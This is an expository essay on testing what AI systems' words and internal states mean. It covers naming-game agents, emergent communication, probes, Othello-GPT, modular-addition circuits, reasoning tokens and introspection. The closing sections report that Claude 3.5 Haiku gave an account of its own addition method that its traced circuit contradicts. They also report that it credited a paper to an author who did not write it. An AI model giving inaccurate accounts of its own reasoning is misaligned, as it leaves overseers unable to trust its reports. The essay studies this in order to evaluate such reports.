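In 1999, the AI researcher Luc Steels ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind, which he describes in *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015). Pairs of movable cameras faced a white board with coloured shapes on it. Programs called agents took turns controlling the cameras and played a guessing game:

1. The agent in the role of speaker looks at part of the board and picks one shape as the topic. It then searches for a category that fits the topic and none of the other shapes in view.
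2. It utters the word that it associates most strongly with this category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables.
3. The hearer looks up the word in its own vocabulary, finds a shape that fits, and turns its camera towards that shape, which counts as pointing.
4. If the hearer has pointed to the topic, both agents strengthen the link they used between the word and a category, and weaken competing links.
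5. If the game fails, the speaker points to the topic. The agents weaken any link that misled them, and a hearer that didn't know the word guesses what it meant.

The agents also have to make their own categories. Each one measures features such as colour, size and position on scales from 0 to 1. When it needs a finer distinction, it splits a scale in half, and then in half again. An agent cannot look up another agent's categories and can only see where the other agent's camera is pointing.

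In one recorded game, the speaker saw three shapes and chose the blue one as the topic.

| Shape | Reading on the blue scale | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| green | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| red | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The range from 0.25 to 0.5 on the blue scale distinguished the topic, a blue shape, from the other shapes, which were at zero. The speaker had three words for this range, none with a record of success, and chose "xagadude" at random. The hearer did not know the word, so the game failed. After the speaker pointed to the blue shape, the hearer stored "xagadude" with the same range of blue, because that feature distinguished the shape best. But the blue shape was also furthest to the left, so the hearer might have taken the word to mean "left". The two agents would then have understood each other well enough until a blue shape appeared on the right.

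Agents come to share words because each success makes the next one more likely. In a later version for humanoid robots, the hearer keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each link between a name and an object. After a success, it multiplies the scores of the link it used and all competing links by 0.8, then adds 0.2 to the score of the link it used. If two names for the same object both start at 0.5, one success moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, and another success for the same name moves them to 0.68 and 0.32. When the agent speaks, it prefers the name with the higher score, which gives other agents more chances to learn that name.

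### The Talking Heads vocabulary

The cameras were in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris, and the agents travelled between them over the internet. In four months, just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games. They created 8,000 words, but many were short-lived. Eight words for colours and positions came to account for about 80% of use. During the first 200,000 games, the success rate was generally between 70% and 80%. With three shapes in view, a hearer that pointed at random would succeed a third of the time.

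The agents needed reliable pointing. At a later exhibition in London, underground trains passing beneath the gallery shook the cameras out of position, so the agents received wrong feedback and their vocabularies occasionally fell into chaos. *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, reports a test of this effect in a simulation with 20 agents and ten meanings. No shared language formed while pointing was very unreliable, but one formed after the researchers made pointing accurate. When they then made pointing as unreliable as before, the agents still succeeded at a very high rate.

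Some human words entered the agents' vocabulary because the public could teach them words through a website, but teaching an agent a word did not fix its meaning. A few days into the experiment, Steels told his colleagues that "green" apparently meant red at the Paris site. Anyone who read the word as English would have misunderstood it, just as someone who trusted the labels on the adding machine with crossed wires would have misread the machine.

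### Success with different meanings

Steels and his team could find out what a word stood for by inspecting the agents' memories. "Wogglesplat", for example, was mostly linked to a horizontal position below 0.25, so it meant roughly "left". This was easy because the researchers had built the scales and knew which one measured horizontal position. They could check that label by sliding a shape across the board and watching the number change.

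The contents of these memories show that a game can succeed even if the agents mean different things by the same word. Steels gives the example of "tisame", which a speaker may use for a shade of grey while the hearer takes it to mean a position somewhat right of centre. If the grey shape is in that position, the hearer will point to it, and neither agent can discover from this game that they disagree.

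A new scene can expose a difference in meaning between speaker and hearer. The meaning of "bozopite" shifted between "large in area" and "wide", because shapes with a large area are usually wide as well. Suppose the board has one shape 10 centimetres wide and 50 high, and another 30 wide and 10 high. The first has the larger area, 500 square centimetres against 300, but the second is wider. If the speaker means area and the hearer understands width, communication will fail. In the experiment, "large in area" eventually became the dominant meaning.

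In the game for humanoid robots, ten agents had to name 15 objects, and they came to succeed in more than 90% of games. But their memories contained many more than 15 named things. An object looks different standing up than lying down, and the agents had been naming views of objects instead of the objects themselves. The researchers then enabled the robots to track an object while somebody moved it, so that an agent could treat two views as the same object. The number of named things fell to 15, and the agents were as successful as before. An observer who knew only the success rate could not have told whether a name stood for an object or for one view of it.

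### Whether the games solve the grounding problem

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), Steels claimed that experiments like these had solved Harnad's problem. He accepted part of Searle's criticism of earlier machines. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, could obey a command to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid, but its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" applied to. He thought people also supply the meanings when a robot learns words from labelled examples.

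In Steels's experiments, agents developed both the words and the categories. In one game about coloured samples, 20 agents started with no categories or words for colours and came to succeed almost every time. Steels called success in the games the "objective test" of his claim, because agents that failed to coordinate their words and categories would succeed only by chance.

The test is objective in that Searle would have to record the same scores. But it is a weak test of what the words mean, as "tisame" and the robots' names for views make clear. A high score shows that a word carries enough information for the hearer to choose correctly among the objects in front of it.

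Another objection concerns how much the designers supplied. Steels and colleagues say they programmed the steps of the game into every agent and assumed that agents would cooperate. They call it an open problem how agents could come to share such routines without a programmer. They also gave all the agents the same kind of sensors and the same method of dividing up the scales. And they decided that pointing to the speaker's topic would count as success. Without that rule, a hearer that turned to a different shape would not have made an error.

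The results of these experiments depend heavily on the decision to make the agents cooperate. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that meaningful communication might emerge when agents cooperate, but not when they are in full competition. In full competition, the hearer loses whenever the speaker wins, so it would do best to ignore what the speaker tells it.

The objection doesn't show that the designers supplied the content of each word, because they did not choose "wogglesplat" and had to look inside the agents to find out that it meant "left". Anyone who applied the zero semantical commitment condition strictly would still reject the experiment. The objection is more convincing about error, where the agents are in the same position as the robot that looks for its charging dock.

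The words in these games also cover only a small part of language. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, thinks research is most needed on the step from words that point to things to words that get their meaning from relations with other words. An agent can learn a word for blue from blue shapes, but it can't learn "serendipity" from any arrangement of shapes. Steels himself says perception will never ground that word, and he limits his claim to words that perception can ground.

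### Neural networks that succeed without concepts

Researchers have run similar games with neural networks, whose internal states have no labelled scales. In one version, two networks, a sender and a receiver, get the same pair of photographs. The target is marked only for the sender, which transmits a symbol. The receiver then has to choose the target, and training rewards correct choices.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that the two networks in this game represented the photographs in almost perfectly matching ways, but that these representations did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown. If a symbol appeared with several photographs of dogs, an observer who wrote down "dog" as its meaning could easily have been wrong.

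According to *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), this is perhaps unsurprising, because networks can win such games with codes for very low-level features of an image, possibly even its pixels. For example, a symbol that means only that the top half of a photograph is brighter than the bottom half would distinguish a dog under a white sky from a cat on a snowy lawn at dusk, even though it has nothing to do with animals.

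Making the game harder doesn't necessarily force the networks to use concepts. In another version, the sender sees only the target, and the receiver has to find it among 128 images. Seven yes-or-no facts about brightness could be enough to identify the target, since they can combine in 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 ways. An investigator could check for such codes by replacing the photographs with random dots. If the networks still succeeded, they would be doing so without using anything a person could recognise in a picture.

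Networks may even succeed without using the messages. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of this research, mentions agents with networks large enough to memorise their environment, so they could solve the task without the language they were supposed to develop.

### Messages that make no difference

A message can contain information that the receiver never uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents on simple games in which they could send messages. In one case, the agents appeared to communicate because the messages provided information about what the sender would do next, but the messages had no effect on the other agent or the environment.

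Suppose one agent always sends 1 to another before it goes left and 0 before it goes right. An observer will soon be able to predict the sender's moves and may decide that 1 means "I am going left". But the receiver may make the same choices whatever it is sent. An investigator can test this by swapping the 1s and 0s on their way to the receiver and counting how often its choices change. If they never change, only the observer is using the 1 as a sign.

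This doesn't prove that the 1 has no content. Under a theory on which a state represents whatever it reliably carries information about, the 1 could still represent the move to the left. But the message is not part of a language that the two agents share, and measuring how well messages predict actions cannot show whether a message belongs to such a language.

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* sorts the field's measures into four types: task success, the information messages share with something else, analysis of internal representations, and similarity. Task success alone would not reveal the disagreement over "tisame", and a researcher who looked only for shared information could mistake the sender's habit for communication.

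### Translating a machine's message

If the receiver does use a message, one could try to translate it into English. Programs that translate between human languages usually learn from texts that exist in both. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), which takes its title from a name for the messages that neural networks invent, points out that there are no such texts for these messages. Even if a person and a machine sent messages in the same situation, they might be using them for different purposes. The paper proposes to compare messages by what they would lead a listener to believe about the speaker's situation. In symbols, the meaning of a message is the distribution

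p(x<sub>a</sub> | z<sub>a</sub>, x<sub>b</sub>).

This is the probability that the speaker is in situation x<sub>a</sub>, given that it sent the message z<sub>a</sub> and the listener is in situation x<sub>b</sub>. The best translation is the English message with the most similar distribution.

In each game, two drivers approach a junction and cannot see each other. Networks play the drivers in some games and people play them in others. For each message, the table shows the probability that the speaker is in a given situation.

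| Message | Entering the junction | Waiting | Already past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network's "7" | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| "I'm coming through" | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| "After you" | 5% | 90% | 5% |

The figures for "7" differ from those for "I'm coming through" by a total of 10 percentage points, and from those for "After you" by 150, so the translation is "I'm coming through". A computer can make this comparison without anyone deciding beforehand what "7" means.

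The method cannot separate English messages that people send in exactly the same situations. If drivers said "Stay back" and "I'm coming through" in the same situations and equally often, the two distributions would be identical, although one is an order and the other a report. Somebody also has to choose which situations to list. If "7" indicated the speaker's speed, this table would not show it.

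### Another machine as the checker

A second machine can receive a word and respond to it, so nobody has to interpret the word to see whether it works. But a receiver that trained together with the sender is not an independent check, because the training adjusted both of them until they agreed. A receiver that had learned the vocabulary from other agents would be a better check. If it pointed to the right shapes on boards that none of the agents had seen before, the sender's success would not be due to a code shared with only one partner.

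Another check is to make one agent play both speaker and listener. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* quotes the view that an agent should have no trouble playing a game with itself if a shared language has emerged. This would detect pairs in which each agent speaks in its own words and has only learned to understand the other's. It would not show what the words mean, since an agent that uses "tisame" for a shade of grey would understand itself and pass.

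A computer could also search for disagreements that no researcher had thought of. It could generate thousands of boards, give the same word to two agents, and save every board on which they pointed to different shapes. Boards with tall, narrow shapes would soon turn up among the disagreements over "bozopite". This would be good evidence that the agents applied the word differently, and nobody would have to propose a meaning for it first. Somebody would still have to interpret the results to describe the difference as one between area and width. Even if the search found no disagreements, the agents might share a mistake. For example, two agents with the same kind of camera could both treat a dark shadow as a blue shape.

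The hearer's response also needs interpreting. When a hearer turns its camera towards a blue square on the left of the board, the researchers count this as choosing the square. The same movement could count as choosing the colour blue or the left side of the board. Anyone can measure the camera's angle, but the designers decided which kind of choice it would stand for.

Agents built from language models would make the origin of the meanings harder to trace. They have learned from human writing how people describe a scene, so a word one of them invented for a blue square might just be a substitute for "blue square". A second model might guess the word's meaning because it had learned from much the same writing.

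## Testing what a language model's internal states represent

A language model learns from text that people wrote, but nobody chose the numbers, called activations, that it computes when it runs. Each layer receives a long list of activations, computes a new list and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can copy the list at any point or change it before the next layer receives it. This makes claims about what an internal state represents much easier to test in a language model than in a frog, but somebody still has to propose them.

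*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes three ways to find the activations that go with a concept. Researchers can collect inputs related to the concept and record the activations they produce. They can score the model's outputs for the concept and search for a change in the activations that improves the score. Or they can have a program find recurring patterns in the activations and then work out which concept each pattern matches. The third method doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance, but somebody has to name the patterns.

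### Reading a property off the activations

A probe is a small program that learns to predict a property of the input from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations indicate if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She runs 2,000 sentences through the model, copies the activations from one layer, and labels each sentence "singular" or "plural". She trains the probe on 1,600 of these examples and tests it on the other 400. If it gets 390 right, the activations evidently contain information about grammatical number.

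Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this more precise with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's expected loss, which is its average penalty for giving the right label a low probability, can't be smaller than H(Z | h). So if the expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

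*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with a philosophical tradition that bases representation on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. It argues that if this view is right, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. But information is easy to find in a network. A powerful enough probe could recover the whole sentence and then compute whether its subject is singular or plural. We would learn very little about the model from the probe's success, just as with unrestricted mappings between networks and algorithms.

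### Control tasks

Control tasks, which Harding credits to Hewitt and Liang, help to detect a probe that learns the labels itself instead of reading them from the model's internal states. The researcher replaces the real labels with random ones but always gives the same word the same label. For example, she might toss a coin once for every word in the vocabulary and train the probe to predict the result. Nobody would expect a language model's internal states to represent these results, so a probe that learns them must have memorised which label goes with which word.

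Suppose she tries two probes on whether a word is a noun or a verb.

| Probe | Correct on real labels | Correct on coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| large | 97% | 94% |
| small | 95% | 54% |

The large probe scores higher on the real labels, but it scores almost as high on meaningless ones. The small probe's score is better evidence, because that probe could hardly have reached 95% by memorising. The same precaution would have revealed the problem with the flexible maps that matched an algorithm to untrained networks.

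The researcher still has to decide how large a probe to allow. Harding suggests choosing probes that plausibly approximate how the later layers could read the information. This is a good standard because it depends on the model rather than on what people find convenient, but she admits that nobody has fully worked out which probes meet it. Even a perfect score from a small probe doesn't show that the later layers use the information. They may not, just as the receiving agents in some communication games ignored messages that an observer could use to predict what the sender would do.

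### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher removes some of that information from the model's activations and checks whether the model does worse in the way she would expect. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If she removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should choose "is" and "are" about equally often. If it instead chooses "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, she has changed something other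 than that information, because the model still picks the singular.

The change also has to preserve the other information in the activations, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. An attempt to remove information about grammatical number might also scramble the model's record of which words belong together, and the model might then choose the wrong verb form for that reason instead. Harding recommends training probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same. A researcher can also make random changes of the same size. If these cause as many grammatical errors, the effect of the original change is not evidence about number.

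One popular shortcut is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher copies activations from a second sentence, "The men with the children", and the model should switch to "are". Harding points out that this assumes the activations from the second sentence represent its subject correctly. That is reasonable for such simple sentences, especially if the model continues the second one correctly, but much less so when the researcher is trying to explain a mistake.

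In her own hypothetical example of a mistake, BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until suitable probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping the probes' outputs for other properties the same. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the activations had misrepresented the word. If it doesn't, the researcher's explanation was wrong.

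*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to information and use, but doesn't require that a state be able to misrepresent. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation doesn't have to include misrepresentation. This may be right for a researcher who only wants to know whether a model uses some piece of information. Someone checking a claim about meaning has more reason to keep the requirement, because it is hard to see how a state could be about waltzes if it could never misrepresent them.

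The conditions don't establish whether the meaning belongs to the model. Harding stipulates the task, and what counts as a good or bad result, to avoid the grounding problem. In the waltz example, people decided that the task was to recognise grammatical sentences and that "waltzes" is a noun. The experiment tests whether a certain state functions as a noun label in that task.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

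Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of Othello moves, is a good published case for testing the conditions. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) uses it to argue that researchers should look inside models instead of judging their intelligence by their answers.

Li and colleagues used probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations, which meets the condition of information. When they edited the board state in those activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match, which is good evidence that the model uses this information.

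The same experiment shows that the model's record of the board can be wrong and that the model will act on the error. Suppose the moves so far have left a black disc on D4, and a researcher edits the activations so that they record a white one. The model now predicts moves that would be legal if D4 were white, some of which are illegal in the actual game. To find out whether such errors also occur without interference, a researcher could wait until the model predicts an illegal move, check whether the probes show a wrongly recorded disc, and correct that disc in the activations. If the prediction became legal, the model would have misrecorded the board on its own.

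The choice of labels affected whether linear probes worked. Li and colleagues labelled the discs by colour, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Grzankowski reports that other researchers later found a linear encoding by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model might, for example, record "mine" as 1 and "yours" as −1.

| Disc | Player to move | Model's value |
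|---|---|---|
| black | Black | 1 |
| black | White | −1 |
| white | Black | −1 |
| white | White | 1 |

A black disc has the value 1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half, so a weighted sum can't recover its colour. A more flexible probe can recover it by combining the value with whose turn it is. Researchers could therefore use the labels "black" and "white" to predict the effects of editing the board, even though the model stored the board most directly in a different way.

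Grzankowski compares this to the dispute over what a frog's internal state represents, in which biologists made progress by proposing more specific hypotheses and designing experiments to distinguish them. The comparison is encouraging, but people who knew Othello supplied both sets of labels. The experiments also don't settle what the state is about. The model has never received input from a physical board, and Grzankowski suggests that its state may represent something more abstract. Someone who thought the state was about a different subject with exactly the same structure could accept every result.

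### A network that learned to add

In the clearest test of this kind, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 after 112 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). So 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. The network received each number as one of 113 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that 20 is larger than 19. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

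The network soon memorised the training pairs but kept getting new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The trained network represented each number as a set of positions on circles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network's method as representing numbers as rotations and combining them. Adding hours on a clock works in a similar way. Ten o'clock is 300° round the dial, and three more hours add 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or one o'clock.

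The network mainly used five circles. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, for example, a step is about 44.6°, and 113 steps make exactly 14 turns, so 120 steps end at the same place as 7. The network combines the positions of a and b by the usual formulas for sines and cosines:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

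sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle of one step. The cosine has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct sum.

One circle alone would not reliably pick out the answer. The table shows the scores for two possible answers to 100 + 20, with all five circles counted equally.

| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
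|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

To two decimal places, the circle with frequency 14 can't distinguish 7 from 15, but the five circles together favour 7 by a wide margin.

Nanda and colleagues found that waves of these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This fit could have been an accident of the analysis, so they also changed the network. Most of their tests measured its loss, which is near zero when it gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

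- They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with values from formulas based on single frequencies. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy did not change.
- They removed each of the five frequencies from the output scores in turn. The loss rose significantly every time.
- They removed all the other frequencies instead. The loss fell by 70%, so the network did slightly better without them.
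- They removed from the middle layer the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal chances.

These results are very hard to explain if the circles exist only in the researchers' description. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the effect of removing the five frequencies changed during training. They found that the circular method developed gradually, well before the network could answer new questions. Someone who looked only at its answers during that time would have thought that it was still just memorising.

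This mechanism occurs in more than one kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a model that generates images from other images had also learned to do this sort of addition by turning its inputs into periodic features and combining them with trigonometric formulas.

The analysis depends partly on the researchers' labels, because they had to number the symbols before they could look for waves. They would not have expected a random numbering to give just a few clear frequencies, so the result was not guaranteed. But they could have doubled every number and the sums would still be correct. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 would become 6 + 8 = 14, and 100 + 20 = 7 would become 87 + 40 = 14 after wrapping round. Multiplying by any whole number from 1 to 112 works in the same way, so there are 112 equally good readings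 of the symbols. On the doubled reading, the circle with frequency 14 has frequency 7 instead, but every symbol stays at the same point on it. The experiments support the claim that the network places symbols on circles and combines their positions, but they do not show which of the 112 readings is right.

### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can arrange numbers on the same kind of circle and still add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round to 0 after 58. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input affects a transformer's next step, and it added angles, as on a clock. The other had fixed attention and used a different method, which the researchers called the pizza algorithm.

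In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which is usually inside the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 + 3 and 9 + 4 both equal 1, and the halfway points of both pairs lie on the same line through the centre, at 15°. Every possible sum has its own line, and the network finds the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the halfway point.

This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The halfway point is the centre for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. A circle with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but some pairs are nearly opposite. A pizza network should therefore be less confident about numbers that are far apart on a circle, whereas a clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them. The formula for the pizza scores contains an extra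 factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero as the numbers approach opposite sides.

The network with fixed attention behaved as a network using the pizza algorithm should. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

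The researchers also compared the effects of making the same tiny change to the first number's position and to the second's. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so the effects should match in a pizza network. Their similarity was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the other.

A probe that could read angles would have worked well on both networks, so a researcher who relied on it alone would have missed the difference between them. After the researchers had isolated a single circle, the clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the pizza formula accounted for about 99%. If nobody had thought of the pizza algorithm, 75% might have looked like a reasonably good fit.

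*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract method. It compares this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, is 8. In one pizza network, a group of units that responded strongly to one number also responded to numbers about four steps away. Each group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one. If this is right, the networks may use the same method at one level of detail and different methods at another. But researchers can't tell from the more abstract description which network will do worse on opposite numbers.

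### Reasoning steps without their ordinary meaning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and these steps look easier to interpret than activations because many are in English. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning tokens that a model produces from the reasoning text that a person sees in them. It suggests treating the tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one step to the next. If the model writes "therefore", the word may help it reach the answer even if it doesn't mark an inference.

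Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the steps need their ordinary meaning. They used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid because every step can be checked exactly. To find a short route, a standard search algorithm called A* adds the number of moves taken to reach each square to an estimate of the distance still to go, and explores the squares with the lowest total first. A line such as "create 3 4 c5 c7" means that the search has reached the square at (3, 4), five moves from the start and an estimated seven from the goal.

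The researchers trained one set of models on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* search record and a correct path. They trained another set on the same mazes and paths but swapped the search records at random, so each described a different maze. They also trained models on the paths alone. Here are the results for models trained on one type of maze, in which the passages never form loops.

| Training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid search record |
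|---|---|---|
| paths only | 10.0% | not applicable |
| correct search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| swapped search records | 83.3% | 0% |

The models that learned from swapped records never produced a valid search of the maze they were given, but they solved slightly more mazes than the models that learned from correct records. The difference was much larger for models trained on a second, cave-like maze type. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested these models on an unfamiliar type of cave, those trained on correct records solved 62.1% of the mazes and those trained on swapped records solved 95.4%.

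Even models trained on correct search records did not always produce valid searches. In a separate test with harder mazes, only 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid search. The researchers then gave some models further training that rewarded correct paths regardless of the search records. The accuracy of a model trained on the cave-like mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

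A reader who knows A* would take "create 3 4" to refer to a particular square in the maze. For the models trained on swapped records, this reading is wrong, but the tokens still help. The model computes new activations whenever it writes a token and can use them later, so writing an irrelevant record may give it more computation to use on the maze. Or the tokens may carry information in a code that the checker doesn't recognise. A researcher could investigate by replacing a record the model has just written with another irrelevant one. If the model still found the right path, it would not have been relying on the squares named in the tokens or on a hidden code.

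These were small models with very unusual training. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results for an 8-billion-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text, though they warn that this earlier training makes the results harder to interpret. The experiments show that useful steps can lack their ordinary meaning, but not that they always do.

Arithmetic provides evidence on the other side. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from the steps that models used to solve problems, with little effect on performance. It concludes that the steps mainly store intermediate results. The models multiplied two five-digit numbers better when a special token replaced each intermediate number, so the usual digits were not essential. The special tokens made performance worse on another type of problem, which had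 larger numbers to store.

A researcher can test whether a model uses a number it has written as an intermediate result. Suppose a model calculates 23 × 4 by writing that 20 × 4 is 80 and 3 × 4 is 12, and then answers 92. If she changes 80 to 90 before the model continues, and the answer becomes 102, the model is using that number in the sum. If it still answers 92, it may have another way to get the result, or it may have corrected the error. She would have to look at the activations to tell which.

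*Position* (2025) criticises researchers who take a word such as "aha" in a model's steps as a sign of sudden insight. It also points out that some commercial models show users only a summary of the steps. Users may therefore find the summary convincing without having seen the tokens that helped produce the answer.

### What the observer chooses and what the model decides

The networks that learned addition are far smaller than a commercial language model. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits to do harder tasks. It is also harder to change one property of a larger model's activations without disturbing others, because there are more properties to check.

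Grzankowski discusses GPT-2 Small, an early language model that lies between the two in size, with about 117 million parameters. It can complete sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. If John and Mary go to the shops and John gives somebody a bottle of milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. A person might get the answer by understanding that people don't usually give things to themselves. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in the model that seemed to discard the repeated name and output the other one, a method researchers also looked for in the Pythia models. Grzankowski regards this method as mechanical pattern matching, not competence with the verb "give".

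Suppose a researcher wants to know whether some state in such a model stands for "the person receiving something" or "the name that has occurred once". The original sentence can't distinguish the two, because Mary fits both descriptions. A better one would be "Mary and John went to the shops. Mary was thirsty, so he gave a bottle of milk to". Here Mary receives the milk, but John is the name that has occurred once.

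Several parts of this test depend on the researcher:

- She chooses the candidate concepts, and she may not have thought of the right one.
- She decides which mappings to allow between the activations and those concepts, including how complicated a probe can be.
- She labels the examples, which requires her to understand the sentences.
- She decides which other properties the intervention must leave alone, and what change in the output would count as the expected one.

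She can write all of this down before she runs the model, along with the name each hypothesis predicts after she changes the state. She then has no influence over which name the model produces. Someone who thinks "Mary" means nothing to the model could run the same program and would see the same name.

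## Testing what a language model says its own states mean

When a language model explains its own workings in English, researchers can compare the explanation with what they find inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, which correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the one, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9.

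The researchers traced the calculation and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Combining the results gives 95, and no step in the traced circuit carries a one.

The tracing is an interpretation too, but the two accounts predict different results. Suppose a researcher replaces the state for a final 9 with the state for a final 0, but only in the path that finds the last digit. If the model carries, it should answer 86, because 6 + 0 leaves nothing to carry. If the traced account is right, it should answer 96, the number ending in 6 closest to 92.

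Haiku's explanation was a good description of how people add. The model learned to add from examples and learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in its training made the two agree. The same study found a similar gap between what the model knows and what it acts as if it knows. It credited a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who didn't write it. Recognising his name had apparently weakened its usual tendency to say it can't answer, although it had no such paper of his to recall.

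Even if a model's explanation of its own states is true, an outsider might have been able to work it out just as well, and the explanation's words might mean something only to the people who read them.

### Standards for introspection

People introspect when they learn about their own thoughts by attending to them rather than by watching their own behaviour. Researchers disagree about what the equivalent would be in a language model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses a proposal by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, who count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it.

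This standard is quite weak, because a state can cause an accurate report through text that anyone can read. Suppose an engineer turns up a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly. The model writes a jumbled paragraph and reports, based on that paragraph, that the setting must be high. The report is accurate and the setting caused it, but any reader of the paragraph could have drawn the same conclusion.

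Song and colleagues object to the proposal for this reason and make privileged access the standard. Their definition, as Lindsey quotes it, requires introspection to be more reliable than any method that takes no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Lindsey finds this more convincing and sets a similar standard, under which the report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes in a way that doesn't go through the model's earlier output.

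| Report | Accurate? | Depends on the state? | Beyond what a reader of the text could infer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I carried the one" | no | apparently not | no |
| "I am a transformer", learned in training | yes | no | no |
| "My words are too random", after rereading them | yes | yes | no |
| "I am thinking about love", while researchers stimulate units that produce the word "love" | yes | yes | yes |

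The last report passes all three tests, but the model could have begun with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and the stimulation could then have forced the next word. Lindsey therefore adds a fourth condition, that the model must register something about its state before putting it into words. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence that any model meets this condition.

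### Inserting a concept and asking about it

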